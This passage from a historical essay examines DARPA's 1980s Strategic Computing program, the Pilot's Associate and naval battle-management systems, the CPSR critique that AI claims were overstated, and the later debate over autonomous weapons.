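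These vehicles would be a fair answer to the claim that DARPA could not build the technology, but the critics made a different argument. A program that learns to drive from examples does not show that anyone can codify common sense, and driving is a poor test of whether a machine can decide reliably in a military crisis. A car that meets something strange can usually slow down, stop and wait for help, but a missile defence system with a few seconds to act cannot. Martin Marietta's vehicle was already meant to ask its operator for help if it could find no acceptable route.

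Roads also differ from battlefields in that nobody is normally trying to fool the car. The radar failed because an enemy used a new manoeuvre. A learning system might well cope with four aircraft fanning out if its training included something similar, but the enemy can then try something else. So a good safety record in traffic is only limited evidence of how a machine will behave in war.

### Telling combatants from civilians

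The argument about machines and the unexpected has continued in the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Suchman has argued in this debate that machines cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, gave the example of children playing with toy guns. A camera may easily pick out the shape of a gun, but whether the person holding it is a fighter depends on what is happening around them, and the possibilities are as hard to list as the things that might happen on the way to a friend's house.

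In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon*, Suchman also raises an objection that does not depend on accuracy, so better cameras would not answer it. She argues that people now act so much through their technologies that they urgently need to bring their own deliberation back into decisions about who lives and who dies.

Suchman is the clearest documented link between the 1984 article and this debate. She has described Strategic Computing as very similar to many things going on today, and in *Unpriming the pump* (2018) she responded to a briefing paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Other similarities probably do not reflect CPSR's influence. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who campaigned for a treaty, lists among the common objections that a false alarm might set off automatic retaliation, which is almost exactly what CPSR had warned of. But in *Banning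 Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he traces the early concerns behind the talks to Human Rights Watch and a 2013 UN report, and does not credit CPSR.

Supporters of these weapons answer that machines could do better than soldiers. American and British delegates have told the UN talks that identifying targets automatically can make attacks more accurate and so reduce the risk to civilians. This is a serious reply, because soldiers also make mistakes and machines should be compared with them. Russell thinks machines probably could not recognise legitimate targets better than people in 2015, but he notes that they have improved since. An objection based only on accuracy weakens as machines improve.

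Partly for this reason, Russell came to see the emphasis on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". He points out that the case for greater accuracy assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they already use remotely piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and against different targets, many more civilians could die even if each weapon makes fewer mistakes. He mainly fears weapons that work, because a small group could release a million cheap flying weapons at once, without having to supervise each one, and kill everybody of a chosen age, sex or ethnic group in a city.

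Russell also observes that an autonomous weapon is in one way easier to build than a driverless car. The car must not make mistakes, but a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough by military standards, and an army can send three in case one fails. His figure covers only how often the attack succeeds, and doesn't distinguish a weapon that misses harmlessly from one that kills a bystander. An army could therefore be willing to buy a weapon long before it was reliable enough to satisfy Suchman.

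The best-known case is from Libya, where the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone filled with explosives, was used in March 2020. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025), an interview with Suchman, opens with this case. A UN report found that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data connection to their operators. According to Russell, they hunted retreating fighters, so the objection in this case was to deliberate attacks on those fighters, not to mistaking civilians for combatants.

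Russell calls fully autonomous weapons a reality, while Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe them as largely a conceptual possibility. They disagree mostly because they define the term differently. Bächle and Bareis mean weapons completely beyond human control, while Russell means weapons that choose their targets after launch. Russell's definition is more useful here because a commander can decide to launch a weapon without knowing whom it will attack.

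Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane weapons. By the time Russell wrote, 30 of them supported a treaty to ban the weapons, but the United States and Russia had blocked negotiation of binding rules. In 2021 the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and that year's round of talks failed. Russell and a group of supporters and opponents of a ban had considered setting a minimum size for autonomous weapons as a compromise, to rule out swarms of small ones that kill people. This would have let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, aircraft and tanks, and an armed version of the vehicle DARPA imagined in 1983 would have remained legal.

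## Battle management and the Pilot's Associate: were the claims for AI overstated?

DARPA wanted the Army's vehicle to act on its own, but it designed the Navy's and the Air Force's systems to advise a person. The two advisory systems are therefore a better test of the critics' charge that DARPA meant machines to take over human judgment. They also help test the critics' complaint that AI researchers promised more than they could deliver.

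### What the Navy's system would do

The commander of a carrier group has to keep track of ships, aircraft and submarines at once. Computers already supplied commanders with data in 1983, but DARPA wrote that none of them directly helped with generating options, judging uncertainty or weighing conflicting goals. The battle management system would do this in five steps:

1. It would display a detailed picture of the battle area, including enemy and friendly forces, electronic warfare and the weather forecast.
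2. It would list what the enemy might intend, rank the possibilities by likelihood and give reasons for the ranking.
3. It would propose courses of action, drawing on past experience and on what it held about both sides' capabilities.
4. It would run a very fast simulation of each course of action and compare the likely outcomes. The criteria included protecting the force, damaging the enemy and keeping to the rules of engagement.
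5. Once the commander had chosen, it would write the operation plan and send it out. It would then compare events with the simulation, to show whether he needed a new plan.

After each phase of the fighting, the system would also revise its own rules in the light of the results.

DARPA estimated that the battle management system would need about 20,000 rules, ten times as many as the average expert system then had, and a processing speed of 10 billion instructions a second. Handling the commander's questions in ordinary English would alone need about a billion instructions a second.

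The second step is the weak point, because the later steps depend on it. If the system misjudged what the enemy wanted, it would propose responses to the wrong threat and then test them in a simulation based on the same mistake. Comparing the simulation with real events might expose the error, but only after the commander had acted on it.

### Who would decide

In DARPA's design, the commander would choose the course of action. The Pilot's Associate was likewise meant to help the pilot, "not replacing but complementing" him. Each pilot would train his own, for example by instructing it to adjust the controls the way he preferred if enemy fire damaged a wing. It would also include advice from experienced pilots for a newcomer on his first day of combat.

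This is further evidence that the critics exaggerated how far DARPA wanted machines to replace people in critical decisions. Their quotations also make the two systems look more independent than they were. In the text that Computers and People reprinted, they quote DARPA's description of battle management as far as the words about explaining the rationale for each option. They omit the rest of the sentence, which continues "to the decision maker" and then describes a plan for carrying out the option that the decision maker has selected.

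They also wrote that the Pilot's Associate would need the "ability to accept high-level goal statements or task descriptions". DARPA used that phrase about autonomous vehicles, three pages earlier in the plan. The mistake matters because a machine that accepts a goal and works out how to reach it has much more freedom than an assistant that watches the fuel system. A reader who knew the plan only from the article would have thought DARPA wanted to give that freedom to a machine in a fighter's cockpit.

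The critics were wrong about what DARPA proposed for the Navy and the Air Force, but they had grounds to doubt that the human choice would always be meaningful. A commander could choose only from a list that the system had written and ranked, with its own predictions of how each option would turn out. DARPA justified both systems by pointing out that people in combat have too much information and too little time, but those people are also the least able to check the advice they get. DARPA also wanted the Pilot's Associate to start some actions on its own, where the pilot had arranged this beforehand. It expected much of the battle management technology to be useful for missile defence, where it foresaw almost complete reliance on automation.

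### The charge of overstatement

The critics argued that AI researchers had promised too much and that this was dangerous. The appeal of AI had led researchers to seek more and more funding, and they made promises to get it. Many of the promises proved harder to keep than they had expected. In the 1950s, for example, people widely believed that fully automatic machine translation would soon arrive, but by 1985 it still had not. The critics attributed the excessive promises to naivety, optimism and the habit of exaggerating in research proposals.

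The critics thought that researchers then hid the shortfall, often unintentionally, by changing what their words meant. When a program failed to reason or understand, researchers began to use "reasoning" and "understanding" for whatever it did do. Policymakers still took the words in their ordinary sense, and so trusted the machines too much. The critics wrote "we" throughout this passage because they were describing their own profession.

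DARPA's plan sometimes describes machines in words normally used for people. An expert system "explains" its advice by listing the rules it used, which is useful but much less than a staff officer does when a commander asks him why. DARPA put quotation marks around "explain" in one place, and around "see" when it described the vehicle's cameras, so it evidently knew that it was stretching the words. But it used no such marks when it wrote that the battle management system would be capable of "comprehending uncertain data".

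Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, went further when he asked the House Armed Services Committee for money in early 1984. Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied a trade-paper report of the testimony to an online forum. Cooper told the committee that the new machines would understand connected speech in natural English sentences, and see and understand images from television cameras. He said that the balance of military power could well depend on applying "superintelligent computers" to the control of advanced weapons. He admitted that the voice system DARPA had demonstrated had a limited vocabulary.

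The three critics cited the same trade-paper report in their article, but for a different phrase. They relied on Cooper's irritable remark to the Senate about a president who couldn't make a mistake. The House testimony would have supported their argument better, because it was a prepared argument for a budget and was about Strategic Computing.

Words also shifted in the opposite direction, which the critics did not mention. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, led a group at Carnegie Mellon University that built a system to help run an aircraft carrier below decks. Roland and Shiman recount that Keith Uncapher, the head of a research institute that worked for DARPA, asked him how much AI was in it. "None," said Newell, who thought that once something had a practical use it was no longer AI. Researchers who talk like this make the field's promises look emptier than they were, because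 they stop counting systems as AI once they work.

### What the Pentagon's advisers thought

The best official evidence on whether DARPA promised too much is the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by outside experts who advised the Pentagon. The report is dated 8 December 1984, the same month the critique appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but the experts had presented their findings in May, so they were not responding to CPSR. They were not entirely independent of DARPA, however, because Cooper sponsored their work.

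They thought DARPA was "absolutely right" to build the programme around the vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the battle planner. But they warned their colleagues not to believe "that anyone knows exactly how to do" the vision, the free conversation between pilot and machine, or the understanding of a changing battle that these required. Computer scientists could solve what the experts called primitive toy problems in those areas. They gave these rough figures for the distance still to go:

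| | Laboratory demonstration | Life-or-death use |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 |
| Time to respond | 1 day | 1 second |

Faster computers would close only part of this gap. The experts expected machine intelligence to be the slowest and most doubtful part of the work. Writing the rules, they remarked drily, required "nothing more than a full rational understanding of the human behavior" that the program was to imitate. They thought collecting the rules might cost more than everything else combined. Until recently, each rule had cost about $1,000. At that price, the 20,000 rules for the Navy's system would have cost $20 million. DARPA had budgeted $48 million for all three applications over the first three years.

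The experts disagreed sharply about how soon any of this would work. Their chairman, the biologist Joshua Lederberg, worried that their hopes might distort what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. The report traces much of the dispute to the "uninhibited promises" of earlier AI research. On this point Cooper's own advisers agreed with CPSR. They nevertheless agreed, with remarkably little argument, that the programme was well worth the money.

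Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at Xerox PARC, where CPSR had begun, reached a similar conclusion in *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, which *Communications of the ACM* published five months after the critique. He found the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled, with some problems of definition, "but basically sound".

Both replies are persuasive about research, because DARPA could miss half its targets and still benefit from the other half, and nobody would be hurt. But the critics had said they were not objecting to the technology base. They feared what would happen if commanders believed the promises, and sound research does not remove that danger. If anything, the Defense Science Board's table makes the danger look worse, because it shows how little a commander can learn from a successful demonstration about a system on which lives depend.

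### The Pilot's Associate

In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams to build the Pilot's Associate. Lockheed led eight companies and universities and received $13.2 million, while McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three companies and received $8.8 million. Each team paid half the cost of its work, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the Air Force's next fighter. The design combined five expert systems, which dealt with the mission plan, the state of the aircraft, the situation outside, tactics and communication with the pilot.

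Lockheed demonstrated its version in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. According to the Good Science Project, the system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight, but Lockheed had not used the fastest machines available, and the planners expected parallel computers to make up the difference by about 1990. A second demonstration, in November 1989, added imperfect sensor data.

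The harder problems were in the software. Each expert system had its own objective, so the systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers got round this well with a map of plans and goals, which the program used to infer what the pilot was trying to do. But they could not get the system to recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft and predict where those aircraft would end up. The radar in DARPA's plan had failed at the same kind of problem.

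By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not go into service. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who ran the work for the Air Force, wrote that year that the project had often needed "nonexistent technology", such as methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling what a pilot wants. The project also lacked ways to check that a large set of rules would behave properly, a gap similar to the one critics had described in 1984. Banks and Lizza did not consider the project a failure, since DARPA had wanted the applications to show researchers what was missing.

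Some of the promises about speech recognition were met. Roland and Shiman record that by the autumn of 1989 a Carnegie Mellon program recognised a thousand words from any speaker, with 94 per cent accuracy and almost as fast as people talked. It could not yet cope with noise and stress, which are both common in a fighter cockpit.

### What the Navy got

DARPA split the Navy's project into two systems, one for Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and one for a carrier at sea. At Pearl Harbor, the developers set up a test room near the operations centre and gave it the same data as the headquarters. They kept it separate so that a fault could not affect real operations. Naval officers used each version and told the developers what to change.

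The first program, which the Navy installed in June 1986, monitored the readiness of ships and helped staff assign them to tasks. By 1987 the Navy used it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that had taken the staff 15 hours. Officers could question it in ordinary naval language through another program with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. That program could be said to "understand" English only in the narrow sense the critics had complained of, but this was enough for the task.

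The Good Science Project calls the naval systems a clear success, which is fair for fleet readiness. But keeping track of one's own ships was the easiest part of what DARPA had described. Four more expert systems were supposed to compare the two sides' strength, simulate campaigns, write operation plans and help with strategy. Work on the first of these began only in August 1987, nearly a year late, and work on the other three did not start until the following year. The 1987 record at Pearl Harbor is therefore good evidence that an expert system could save a naval staff a great deal of time, but almost no evidence that one could judge an enemy's intentions.

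The shipboard system came closer to use in battle. The Navy tried it on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986, found it useful in exercises that May, and sent an improved version on a six-month voyage in the western Pacific. One part was meant to recognise and announce threats, but the system could not keep up with events.

Secrecy made the program harder to improve. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearance, and many did not want one. They had to guess what kind of information the Navy would enter and invent data to test the program. When the Navy sent a version back for more work, it first removed everything secret, so the researchers never saw which facts their program had been using and could hardly have discovered which situations it was missing.

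### The logistics planner

DARPA's most celebrated success in military planning came in 1991 with DART, a program that helped staff schedule the movement of troops and supplies. An exercise in November 1989 had exposed serious bottlenecks in this work. A year later, as the United States prepared for war with Iraq, engineers built a prototype in eight weeks, and planners used it to work out how to move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia. DART could revise a plan quickly when circumstances changed, an ability DARPA had found lacking in the computers of 1983.

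DARPA's often-repeated claim that by 1995 DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years rests on an estimate of what the military would have spent without DART, which nobody could measure. DARPA also had an obvious interest in the claim. The program was plainly valuable, but the claim is better read as an agency's praise for its own investment than as an audited sum.

DART also worked in conditions that suited it, because planners could check a schedule before using it and redirect a ship that had gone to the wrong port. The critics did not object to using computers for this kind of work.

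### Which of the critics' examples still hold

The critics named only one broken promise, machine translation, and that example is now out of date. Anyone with a smartphone can translate a page or a conversation between major languages in moments. The researchers of the 1950s were right that machine translation could be done, though it took longer than they predicted.

The comparison with a small child has aged almost as badly. The critics were right that the expert systems of 1985 had less common sense than a child, but today's language models can give sensible advice about a fallen tree, a flat tyre and many other things that nobody listed for them. Engineers achieved this by training programs on enormous amounts of text instead of writing down rules. So the critics' doubts about codifying common sense have held up much better than their example of what computers lacked.

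The charge of overstatement was correct for expert systems, which DARPA had called perhaps the most stunning of the recent advances. Roland and Shiman call software the weak link of Strategic Computing. Programs written for specific jobs often worked and found buyers, but researchers never produced the general-purpose reasoning that the plan had described. In the late 1980s Jack Schwartz, who then ran DARPA's computing office, declined to put more money into expert systems because they showed little promise of reaching their goals.

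### From advice to attack

The Defense Science Board had told its members not to expect the plan to produce "smart weapons", because it was a plan for developing technology. Less than two years later, in the summer of 1986, DARPA added smart weapons to Strategic Computing and gave contracts to seven teams led by large defence companies. The teams were to design an uncrewed aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory and launch bombs at a target, and a bomb that could navigate by itself. The computer for these weapons had to be about the size of a soup can.

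Roland and Shiman note that CPSR had predicted this outcome for the Army's vehicle. They also conclude that the programme never produced the autonomous weapons CPSR had feared. The critics misread what DARPA wanted for the commander and the pilot, but they judged the direction of the research better than the Pentagon's own advisers did.
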